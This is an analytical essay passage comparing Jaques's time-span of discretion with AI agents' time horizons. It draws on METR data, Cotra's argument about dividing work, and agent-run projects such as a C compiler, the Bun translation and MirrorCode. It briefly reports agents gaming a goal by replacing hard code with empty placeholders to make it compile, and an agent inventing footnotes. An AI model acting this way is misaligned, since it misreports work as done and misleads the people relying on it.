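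In one of Jaques's own cases, a plant manager had tasks of two, three and five years, in areas such as installing equipment and extending the plant. The longest task sets the level, so the role has a time-span of five years. But these projects take up little of the manager's time, and his boss might not think to mention them. An analyst would naturally start with the running of the plant, where Laner and colleagues found no tasks longer than about a year and a half. An analyst who missed the longer projects would record a year and a half, which is 70% too low.

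The procedure is different for someone who does one task at a time, such as a clerk who checks invoices. Suppose the clerk's manager expects 30 to 35 invoices a day. A clerk who slows down to 28 or 29 will be about 15 short of the minimum after two working weeks. The manager may only just notice the shortfall by then, and will need another week or two to be sure something is wrong. The role's time-span is therefore about four working weeks, even though each invoice takes about 15 minutes.

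### Layers or shadings

The table below lists Jaques's levels, which he called strata. The typical posts come from Gould's 1985 study, *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries*. The last column, based on figures from Craddock and Koplowitz, shows the pay employees consider fair at the bottom of each level, as a multiple of the pay at the bottom of level 3.

| Level | Time-span | Typical post in business | Fair pay |
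|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day to 3 months | Shop-floor or office worker | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3 months to 1 year | First-line manager | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 years | Head of a department | 1 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 years | General manager | 2 |
| 5 | 5 to 10 years | Head of a subsidiary | 4 |
| 6 | 10 to 20 years | Head of a group of subsidiaries | 8 |
| 7 | 20 to 50 years | Head of a corporation | 16 |

Jaques claimed that his seven levels were natural divisions he had found, not arbitrary divisions of a continuous scale. O'Reilly's *Role Complexity and Task Complexity*, an extract from a book that summarises Jaques's theory, describes the layers as "real in the geological sense", with observable boundaries between them. Ivanov, in *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*, explains that people pass from one level of ability to the next with no state in between.

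On this view, an employee just above a boundary works differently from one just below it. An employee at level 1 decides how to produce an output that others have specified. An employee at level 2 has to judge what each case needs, and one at level 3 designs procedures for a series of cases.

Jaques's evidence for the boundaries came from asking employees where they took problems they couldn't solve. Craddock and Koplowitz report that these employees went to their "real" boss, someone at the next higher level of complexity whose time-span lay beyond the next boundary. This would be a good way to find layers if the analyst didn't already know where the boundaries should be. But people may also choose whom to ask for other reasons, such as who has the time or authority to help.

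The pay figures aren't evidence of breaks at the boundaries between levels. Craddock and Koplowitz describe a fair-pay scale with a kink at six months, in the middle of level 2. If employees felt that their work changed in kind at three months or a year, one might expect kinks at those points instead.

### Posts that fall on the boundaries

Gould tested the theory on 37 posts in four American academic libraries. He asked employees about their tasks and what pay they would consider fair, then asked their managers for target completion times. He couldn't obtain time-spans for four of the 17 professional posts. Measurement tends to fail, he explains, where lines of authority are weak or where the supposed manager works at the same level as the subordinate. The remaining 33 posts had these time-spans:

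| Time-span | Non-professional posts | Professional posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 | 0 |
| 1 month | 4 | 0 |
| 2 months | 7 | 0 |
| 3 months | 2 | 1 |
| 6 months | 4 | 0 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3 |
| 18 months | 0 | 9 |

Gould concluded that the libraries had three distinct levels of work, with professional and non-professional posts overlapping at level 2. But eight of the 33 posts have time-spans exactly on a boundary, so time-span alone can't determine their level. Gould decided borderline cases by his descriptions of how the employee had to approach the work, which may be right. Among the posts with a three-month time-span, he put the two non-professional ones in level 1 and the professional one in level 2.

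All the time-spans are round numbers, probably because managers think in them. With measurements this coarse, Gould couldn't have seen a break between 11 and 13 months even if there was one.

The pay that employees considered fair rose with time-span, with a correlation of 0.95, but without an obvious jump. Employees in level 1 named $15,000 to $20,000, those in level 2 $20,000 to $30,000, and those in level 3 $30,000 to $35,000 or more. The three employees with time-spans of three months named $18,000 or $19,000, no more than most of those at two months. So time-span was a useful guide to how responsible people felt their jobs were, but the boundary at three months made no visible difference.

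Worth and Brooks found a similar pattern when they interviewed US Army and Coast Guard officers about the longest tasks that commanders gave their subordinates at three levels of command.

| Unit, or Coast Guard equivalent | Jaques's range | Most common longest task | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 3 months to 1 year | 3 months | 3 months to 1 year |
| Battalion | 1 to 2 years | 1 year | 1 to 5 years |
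| Brigade | 2 to 5 years | 2 years | 1 to 5 years |

The most common answers increased with rank, as Jaques predicted, but each was the lowest value in its range. The answers for battalions and brigades covered the same range. Among current commanders, whose memories were fresher, both ranges narrowed to one to two years.

The specific tasks suggest that the most common answers simply reflect how often the army set budgets and issued directives. The longest task at company level was usually managing a quarterly supply budget, and the other tasks took two or three weeks. Battalion commanders' longest tasks came from annual directives on matters such as supply funds and training. If an army set its supply budgets every two months, many company commanders would apparently drop to level 1, even though their jobs would be no easier.

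Worth and Brooks also observed that the longest tasks didn't seem to weigh most heavily on commanders, who gave priority to preparing for combat. They called their work a pilot study that couldn't substantiate a finding, and they didn't say how many officers they interviewed.

### Agreement between raters

Job levels are at least usable if two people can sort jobs into the same ones. *Classification of Jobs into Levels of Work* (Jordan, Mills and colleagues, 1992) reports four reliability studies carried out at the University of Zimbabwe. Only one used levels derived from Jaques, and the others tested two rival schemes. In one study, four panels of students graded six job descriptions by the Paterson method, which sorts jobs by the kind of decisions they involve, and made three errors between them. The same panels made six errors with the Castellion method, a points system with finer grades.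 When one of the researchers used the Castellion method to grade 18 jobs at a company, she agreed with the company's committee on only ten.

For the study of Jaques's levels, two psychologists interviewed each of 16 students to find the highest level at which the student had worked in any activity, including sport and holiday jobs. They agreed on the level of 13 students. Because university students were unlikely to be above level 2, the psychologists were in effect choosing between levels 1 and 2. Jordan and colleagues calculated that two people guessing would agree on at least 13 students only about 1% of the time.

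That calculation assumes that a guesser would choose each level equally often. If both psychologists had put about 80% of students in the same level, they would have agreed on 68% by chance, and on 13 or more of the 16 about one time in five. In all three disagreements, one psychologist had learned of an activity that the other hadn't, and they agreed once they compared notes. Their agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the levels, but they could have agreed just as well about an arbitrary boundary, as two people can agree on who is over six feet tall although nothing special happens at that height.

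Experiments by John Isaac and B. M. O'Connor come closer to testing whether the levels are real. According to Ivanov, they gave the same problems to more than 500 people and found that the results formed several clusters instead of one continuous spread. In other experiments, they trained people to solve a problem, then supplied information faster and faster until their performance collapsed. They identified six levels and attributed the clusters to differences between people rather than between problems. If so, people may differ in kind in how they solve problems. But the experiments didn't involve assignments lasting months or years, so they can't show that these differences appear at three months, one year or two years.

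Jaques's defenders also cite correlations. Craddock and Koplowitz report averages of 0.89 between time-span and fair pay across nine studies, 0.87 between time-span and position in the hierarchy across 12, and 0.915 between position and fair pay across five. These strong correlations are evidence against the charge that nobody had replicated Jaques's work. But they would be just as strong if responsibility rose smoothly with time-span, so they don't support the claim that work falls into layers.

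### Analysts who never agreed

In an 18-month trial of the method, funded by the US Navy and run partly in factories around San Francisco, Laner and colleagues found that equally competent analysts got different time-spans for the same jobs. The problem was worst in low-level roles, where they knew of no analyst who would defend even his own results with complete confidence. Jaques allowed a rounding error that they put at about 20% either way. A role measured at one year could therefore have a true time-span of about 10 to 14 months, which could put it on either side of a boundary between levels.

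GO Society's *Time Span of Discretion and Levels of Work* is a talk by someone who wrote descriptions of the levels with David Billis. The speaker recalled that perhaps six people besides Jaques could claim to be time-span analysts, and "we never agreed". The speaker argued that people invented measurement to settle disputes, but a time-span analyst has to ask a manager for a decision, and "decisions aren't measurements". Managers understood the written descriptions much more quickly than time-spans. Telling someone to set up a system instead of handling individual cases makes clear what they should do differently, which telling them to work at an 18-month time-span does not.

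Glacier's own wage earners refused to let time-span replace job evaluation, even as a trial. Laner and colleagues suspected that these workers wanted credit for effort, experience and ingenuity as well as discretion. Estimates of fair pay varied most for the lowest-level jobs. One of the researchers, Grossman, proposed measuring the total value of the staff time, equipment and materials that an employee can commit before anyone checks. Two employees with six-month assignments would then get different scores if one controlled a laboratory and the other a desk.

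Even so, they judged time-span a valuable tool, because no other measure could compare jobs at every level of a hierarchy on one scale. They preferred Jaques's earlier version, in which the analyst also interviewed the employee and reported a range instead of a single longest task.

### The five-year plan

A harder objection is that a task's duration may have little to do with how far ahead someone has to think. In *Time Span of Discretion Matters, and not Complexity*, Christian quotes the consultant Donald Brooks, who says that a planner given five months to write a five-year plan has a five-month task. Christian replies that someone who can't think five years ahead won't write a good plan.

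A reader defended Jaques by distinguishing the task from the role. The reader argued that whoever is accountable for the plan's results should also own the plan, and so has a five-year task, while someone who only helps prepare it may have a much shorter one. This is a good answer for grading managers, but the reader conceded that time-span can't measure a task's complexity. Christian's planner may have to think as far ahead as the executive who carries out the plan.

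People can also compress difficult work into less time. Jaques accepted that his boundaries applied to armies in peacetime and that time-spans would shrink in war. Christian cites a 1986 paper by Paul Cashman and David Stroll in which executives shortened their time-spans to cope with rapid change. If the boundaries applied in war, a general who planned a campaign in three weeks would be classed as doing level 1 work, which is surely wrong. Limiting the boundaries to peacetime avoids this result, but it also means that the same number of months can correspond to different levels of difficulty in different circumstances.

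### Time-spans and AI horizons

Jaques's time-spans and the time horizons of AI agents are both lengths of time, but they measure different things.

| | Time-span of discretion | AI time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Describes | A role | An agent |
| Length of | The longest assignment before review | A task that the agent can complete |
| Clock | Calendar time | Human working time |
| Success | What the manager expects | Usually 50% |
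| Source of the number | The manager's decision | Results on timed tasks |

If a manager gave an agent a five-year assignment today, the role would have a time-span of five years even if the agent couldn't do the work. Pachocki describes OpenAI's intern by how long it can work autonomously, which is closer to Jaques's idea but still concerns what the system can do.

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the invoice clerk. If the clerk's invoices were like METR's tasks, an agent with a 15-minute time horizon could check half of them correctly. The clerk's time-span is four working weeks, or 160 hours, which is 640 times as long. An agent doing the clerk's job would need to be far more reliable than 50%, but it wouldn't need a 160-hour horizon, because each invoice takes only a short time.

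If the plant manager spends a tenth of his time on his five-year project, it takes him about 1,000 working hours, or half a work-year. Comparing the project's five calendar years with an AI horizon of five work-years would overstate the length of the work tenfold.

Even if we generously treat each assignment as full-time work, Jaques's boundaries mostly don't match the usual thresholds for AI agents. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, so a work-day, a work-week and a work-month of 167 hours all fall within level 1, with the work-day at its lower edge. An agent's horizon would have to double about six times to grow from eight hours to 500, and the agent would stay at level 1 throughout. Six doublings would take 3.4 years if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or 1.8 years if it doubles every 3.6 months.

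Some AI thresholds coincide with Jaques's boundaries, though they are not based on his work. Level 1 starts at one work-day, and level 3 starts at one year, the duration Kokotajlo requires. Jaques found no boundary between one day and three months, so if his boundaries are real, they are evidence against a change in kind at 40 or 167 hours. If they are only convenient divisions, they give no reason to expect a break at any duration. Analysts also disagreed most about time-spans in level 1, so the method would be a poor way to look for smaller breaks within that level.

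## Whether a month-long project is one task or many short ones

A month-long project may be one connected piece of work or a list of short jobs. If most such projects are lists of short jobs, an agent could complete them with a time horizon well below 167 hours, and a work-month threshold would come too late to serve as a warning.

METR excludes work that people could trivially split up, such as a thousand one-hour maths problems. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

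Most large projects fall somewhere between maths problems and debugging in how easily they can be divided. They can be split into shorter tasks, but only after someone has worked out how to divide them and how to combine the results. METR sets no limit on how much of that work still counts as trivial.

### Cotra's argument that long work comes apart

METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that longer human work is easier to divide. In January 2026 she had forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Claude Opus 4.6's result the next month, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours and began to doubt that the horizon means much at that length.

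Her argument rests on examples of software work at four lengths.

| Length | Example | How well it divides |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Debug one failing test | Hardly at all, because each step depends on all the earlier ones |
| Eight hours | Write a simple browser game | Badly, because work on the rules keeps affecting the graphics and controls |
| One month | Build software with a checkout and a stock-management page | Fairly well, and several people working in parallel are probably fastest |
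| Several years | Most very large projects | Almost always, into milestones for different team members |

Cotra concludes that few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture may be an exception. But she suspects that most software projects of many person-months are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

If this is entirely true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Some agents would spend their two weeks dividing up the work, and others would do the pieces. They would all keep written records so that no single agent had to understand the whole project.

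An 80-hour threshold would then matter more than the 167-hour work-month threshold, which would be late by just over one doubling. That is about seven months if horizons double every 207 days and about four months if they double every 3.6 months.

However, this depends on what "consistently" means. If it means an 80% success rate, and the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, then the agent needs a 50% horizon of 400 hours. It would therefore pass the work-month threshold of 167 hours at 50% success well before it met Cotra's condition.

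The argument also makes it harder to write month-long test tasks. If METR excludes every project that divides easily, it may be left with a small and unusual set, such as bugs that are very hard to fix. If it includes projects that divide with some effort, scores on them could jump suddenly if agents learn to manage other agents.

One of Cotra's METR colleagues suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of one person's working time. Ten people can't debug one failing test much faster than one person. But a 167-hour project that splits into ten equal parts would take ten people about 17 hours, plus the time to divide the work and combine the results. For METR's existing tasks, which run up to about 20 hours, the two measures have been very similar. If they diverge on longer tasks, the horizon as METR measures it could start to grow faster than exponentially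 even if agents keep improving at the same pace.

### The cost of dividing and checking

Cotra doubts the extreme version of her own argument because, even on projects with a lot of formal planning, people benefit from an understanding of the whole project that the task list doesn't capture. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that understanding to do the pieces might itself be a two-month task.

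Two months is about 333 work hours, so an agent with an 80-hour horizon couldn't divide the project. If dividing a project always took a third of the project's length, an agent with horizon h could manage projects of up to 3h. For an 80-hour agent, that is 240 hours, or six work-weeks. If dividing took only a tenth of the length, the limit would be 800 hours. There would be a limit in either case, unless agents could also divide the work of dividing.

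Agents may get further with written plans than people do. Cotra points out that they are cheaper and more patient than people, so they can do far more documentation and tracking than a human team would tolerate.

Someone also has to check the pieces. Suppose a one-year project consists of 25 pieces of 80 hours each, all of which have to work, and each succeeds independently with probability p. If nobody checks the pieces along the way, the project succeeds with probability p^25.

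| Success rate on each piece | Chance that all 25 work |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 34 million |
| 80% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 78% |

A project can still succeed when many attempts fail, if a reliable check catches every failed piece and the agent tries again. Each piece then takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. At 50% success, a project of 25 pieces would need about 50 attempts instead of 25, which is affordable if agents are cheap.

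But retrying helps only when the agent failed by chance. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and an agent with the same pattern would fail some pieces of the project no matter how often it tried. Someone would have to divide the project differently or do those pieces themselves.

Steven Byrnes's month of lidar design would also have been hard to split into short tasks. Ten engineers working a few days each would not have built up the understanding he did, though another engineer might have learned some of it from good notes.

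Cotra's examples are mostly about people working in parallel, but an agent with a short horizon could also work in relay, with each session picking up where the last one stopped. Debugging is hard to do in parallel but may be possible in relay, if each session leaves a log of what it tried. METR's rule excludes tasks that people can easily do in parallel, but not tasks that a series of agents could do with good notes.

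### How people divide a working month

Studies that follow people through a working day find that they rarely do one thing for long. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar, observed five chief executives for *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973). Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. In *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Gloria Mark and colleagues found that office workers spent about 11 minutes on one project before switching to another. At that rate, a 167-hour project would take about 900 stretches of work.

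These figures don't show that the project consists of 900 separate tasks, because the same person returns to it each time and remembers it. Jaques's plant manager likewise fitted a five-year project around much shorter duties. To find out whether a project can be divided into separate tasks, a researcher would have to replace the worker between stretches and see how much worse the results were.

Planning rules are better evidence, because managers use them to give pieces of a project to different people. Under the 8/80 rule, common in project management, a work package, the smallest piece a manager tracks, should take between 8 and 80 hours. A 167-hour project would then have between three and 20 packages. In Scrum, a method popular with software teams, developers often break their work into items of a day or less, according to the *Scrum Guide* (2020).

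The rule's upper limit happens to match the 80 hours in Cotra's example. But managers have reasons to prefer short packages even if the work is closely connected. Short packages are easier to estimate, and a manager who checks each one when it is due will learn of a delay within about two weeks. The people doing them can also talk to one another. Scrum teams meet every day, so a one-day item may depend on a lot that nobody has written down.

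So human practice supports Cotra's claim that people can divide month-long projects, but it doesn't show that they can do so without shared understanding.

### Long projects that agents have attempted

Long projects done by agents are a more direct test. Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research estimate, described earlier, was a horizon of between a month and several years. He limited it to tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't require new ideas, and he assumed that the agent could spend about as much as a human would cost.

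Greenblatt thought the horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's, and that a factor of well over 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of four. Multiplying Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 20 gives 240 hours, and by 100 gives 1,200 hours, or about seven work-months. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

His explanation is that an agent can write a set of tests and then keep improving its program until they pass. If it makes a bad decision, a test fails and it can try something else, so a longer project mostly means more rounds of the same process.

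His evidence included some of his own projects and Claude's C compiler, which Carlini describes in detail in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He also mentioned forthcoming results from METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. These were almost certainly from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. A larger project followed in May, when agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Bun's creator describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026).

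| Project | Size | Estimated human time | Agents' time and cost | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines written | Weeks to years | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | One person designed and revised the tests |
| Translation of Bun | 535,496 lines translated | Three engineers for a year | 11 days, about $165,000 | One engineer monitored closely |
| gotree, a MirrorCode program | About 16,000 lines in the original | 2 to 17 weeks | 14 hours, $251 | None |
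| Greenblatt's two software projects | Undisclosed | 3 to 30 years | Not stated | One to two hours of written guidance, then reminders |

Greenblatt's agents did not finish his two projects. He estimated that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work, between 1% and a third of the total. One program matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked features. METR scores most tasks as a success or a failure, so it might have counted both projects as failures. Greenblatt has not said what the programs were, so outsiders can't check his estimates.

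### The compiler: one project, many sessions

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, working in parallel without internet access. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. Carlini doesn't estimate how long a person would need. Cotra puts projects of this kind at many weeks or months, and Greenblatt at months to years.

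The agents worked in relay as well as in parallel, over nearly 2,000 sessions that each started with no memory of the earlier ones. They relied on progress files and notes on failed approaches that earlier sessions had left. Even if all 16 agents had run day and night for two weeks, the average session would have lasted only 2.7 hours. This is good evidence that a months-long project doesn't always need an agent that can work for months.

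It also shows that the same project can be easy to divide at one stage and hard at another. At first the project had hundreds of failing tests, and each agent picked a different one. Carlini calls dividing this work "trivial", so by METR's rule much of it was a collection of short tasks.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so having 16 agents was no better than having one.

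Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler known to work, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files in that selection, so the agents could look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another method.

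This supports Cotra's point about the labour of dividing work. The kernel became divisible because an experienced researcher thought of a clever way to split it up. The agents had been free to choose their own approach but had not found a way to divide it.

The finished compiler also suggests that the project's size still mattered. By the end, new features and fixes often broke parts that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults but did not fully succeed. The programs the compiler produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review was that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates coding.

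### Bun: a project that came already divided

Jarred Sumner wanted to move Bun from the language Zig to Rust because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Three engineers would work 6,000 hours in a year, or about four hours for each of the 1,448 files in the original code. In that sense the project was much closer to 1,448 half-day tasks than to one three-year task.

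The files depended on each other, though. Rust code has to specify which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, and that can depend on code in several files. Before the translation started, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules for it with Claude, and agents then traced how the whole program used memory and recorded the results in a shared table. The original authors had already designed the program, so nobody had to decide how to divide it into parts.

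Up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 then worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote code and at least two others looked for mistakes in it. Sumner monitored them for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents kept undoing one another's work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the difficult parts with empty placeholders.

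Bun already had a test suite that worked in any language, with more than a million checks. The new version passed the whole suite on every platform before Sumner adopted it. The suite still missed 19 known faults, according to his account on the Bun website, and the team has since fixed them.

The estimate of three engineers for a year is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The estimate assumes engineers who already know the code well. METR's low-context workers would presumably need longer, so on METR's scale the project may be even larger than he estimated.

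### MirrorCode: long projects without a supervisor

The agents in MirrorCode get no human help, and nobody divides the program into parts for them. They can run the original program and read its documentation but can't see its code, so they have to design the structure themselves. An agent solves a task only if its version produces exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI explains that about a third of these tests are hidden, so the agent can't pass by storing the right answers.

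gotree is a set of tools for biologists with more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7's version passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which is nearly perfect but not a success under the benchmark's own rule. The estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is equivalent to 80 to 680 hours, so the agent may have done half a work-month or four. The other uncertainty is that the programs are open source and the model had probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed at some that they had. It can't rule out that memory helped.

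The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the early results with 56%, but that every model failed at the most complex programs. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to Import AI (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months. These tasks all have the same kind of check, so the failures suggest that larger or more complex programs remain harder even when checking is easy.

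### Two research projects that failed

Agents did much worse when they had to produce original research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the kind of data given to a certain type of model has changed. The researchers had worked on their papers for months.

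Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing.

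The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. The paper's reviewer called this "a huge leap".

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the AI reviewers that the agents consulted found many of the same faults, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

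### Length or ease of checking

The agents made the decisive mistakes in their research projects on the first day, so the projects did not fail because they were too long. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. If the problem had been staying coherent for months, one would expect a good start followed by a slow decline.

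Ease of checking explains more, but the agents' work was checked too. The AI reviewers that worked from the finished drafts kept rejecting them, through as many as fifteen rounds of revision. These rejections were harder to act on than a failed compiler test. An agent can search a failing program for the cause, but when a reviewer objects that the data look hand-picked, the agent has to think of a better study. The agents mostly added caveats instead. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

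If Greenblatt's estimates are roughly right, easy checking isn't enough when a task depends on ideas. In his software projects, the agent made 3 to 12 months' worth of progress. He used much the same set-up on an AI research task that was also easy and cheap to check, improving something that people had already optimised well, and the agent made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

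The compiler, Bun and gotree needed few new ideas because a working program already showed what the result should do for each. That made them easy to specify and check, and the agents knew that a solution existed. None of these projects can show which of these advantages mattered most.

Having something to copy doesn't guarantee success either. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member asked Claude Code to reproduce an interactive web page for an economic model, a job he thought would take a person several days. Claude had the original page and the paper behind it, but many of the results in its version were badly wrong. He spent no more than an hour on this, whereas Carlini put most of his effort into tests that let the agents detect their mistakes.

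The same writer also gave agents from early 2026 a much shorter job, moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. It takes him about two hours and the result is easy to check, but the agents failed. One copied the main text but invented the footnotes. They probably failed because they had to work through a graphical interface, since METR has found horizons on that kind of work to be 40 to 100 times shorter than its main figures. Newer agents may do better.

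Kirgis and colleagues could test the effect of length on research by repeating their method with questions that took the original authors a day, a week and a month. If agents failed even at the day-long questions, they would need better judgement, which a longer horizon on software tasks would not provide. If agents succeeded at the day-long questions and failed only at the month-long ones, project length would explain their failures much better than it does now.

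## Whether success rates change at any particular duration

If agents' work changes in kind at some duration, their success rates should drop sharply there. All agents do worse on longer tasks, but the length at which they start to struggle is longer for better models. A real boundary would be at the same duration for every model. If it were at 40 hours, both weak and strong agents would do much worse on tasks just over 40 hours than on tasks just under.

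Time horizons also kept growing after the best agents reached eight hours. If a work-day were a boundary, growth should have stopped there until developers found a way past it. Agents passed a work-day in February 2026 on METR's figures, and press reports of METR's November measurements give a doubling time of 3.6 months, faster than the long-run rate.

A more direct test covers tasks of up to about 30 hours. Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating a task's length to its difficulty for AI, and the only clear irregularity was the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. That range is far below a work-day, and agents cross it quickly.

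### Three smooth curves

In METR's logistic model, an agent's success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at any particular duration. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average steepness of about 0.6 for each doubling of task length, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that steepness, an agent's 80% horizon is about one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

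Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025):

p = 2^(−t/h)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The formula describes an agent with a constant hazard rate, meaning that each minute of human work in the task carries the same chance of a fatal error. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, even if Tuesday's work requires no new skill.

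Hamilton (2026) tested a more general version in which the hazard rate can change during a task:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, the agent's risk of failure is highest at the start and declines as it works. The table shows all three curves for an agent with an eight-hour horizon, using a k of 0.6 for the declining hazard.

| Task length | Logistic | Declining hazard | Constant hazard |
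|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% | 82% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| 167 hours | 7% | 1.4% | 1 in 2 million |
| 2,000 hours | 0.9% | 1 in 185 million | Practically zero |

None of the curves drops suddenly at 40 or 167 hours, but their predictions differ more as tasks get longer. An employer considering this agent for a month-long project would learn little from knowing that it is below the work-month threshold, because its chance of success could be one in 15 or one in two million, depending on the curve.

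### Which curve fits

Ord thought his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, and preferred it because it has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Hamilton then estimated k for each model and got a value below 1 every time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate.

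The other two curves are hard to tell apart. Hamilton found that the declining hazard fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) compared about a dozen methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model did best, and the declining hazard did about as well as most of the other logistic curves.

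Some of METR's methods, such as isotonic regression, assume no formula. Isotonic regression requires only that success never rises with task length, so it can follow a sudden drop wherever one occurs. If success dropped sharply somewhere below 30 hours, such a method should have predicted the missing results better than a smooth curve did, but none of them beat the fixed-slope logistic. With so few tasks, METR could have missed a small drop, but probably not a large one.

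A hazard rate that falls during a task could mean that agents that survive the early stages have understood the problem and can correct their mistakes. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord warned in his first essay. For example, an agent might have a 32-hour horizon on the easier half of tasks and a two-hour horizon on the harder half. If its hazard rate is constant within each half, its overall success rate is 45% at eight hours, 21% at 40 hours and 1.3% at 167 hours. These rates are close to the declining-hazard column above, even though the agent's hazard rate doesn't fall during any individual task.

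Whether splitting up a long project lowers an agent's chance of success depends on which explanation is right. An agent with k at 0.6 has a 16% chance of completing a 40-hour task as one piece. If it had to start afresh on each of five eight-hour pieces, with nobody checking them, its chance would fall to 3%, because it would go through the risky early stage five times. If the decline in the failure rate comes only from mixing easy and hard tasks, splitting makes no difference, because an easy task divides into easy pieces.

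People's success rates also fall with task length, but more slowly. Hamilton estimates k at about 0.37 for METR's contractors. At that value, a person with an eight-hour horizon would complete 12% of work-month tasks, against 1.4% for an agent with the same horizon. Some of this gap may not be real, because the human figures combine people of different ability, which flattens the curve as combining tasks does. Still, an agent that matches a person on work-day tasks may do much worse than that person on work-month tasks.

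### The jump at one minute

METR's original data contain one visible break at the same task length for every model, a jump in success rates at about one minute that Kwa and colleagues point out. Below one minute are 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote to measure models from before 2023. The tasks above one minute come from a different collection, HCAST, and typically require an agent to use tools and take several steps. Because the kind of task changes at one minute, the jump is not evidence that one minute is itself a threshold.

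An apparent drop can also come from having very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at none of the six tasks between two and four hours long. Most were cybersecurity contests, and the writer suspects that Anthropic avoided training the model for such work because it could be dangerous. But chance alone could explain the result. On the logistic curve, a model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 50 minutes succeeds at roughly a quarter of three-hour tasks. If it either always or never succeeds at a given task, it has an 18% chance of failing all six. Kwa and colleagues also found that it completed some tasks longer than four hours, which a barrier at two hours would have prevented.

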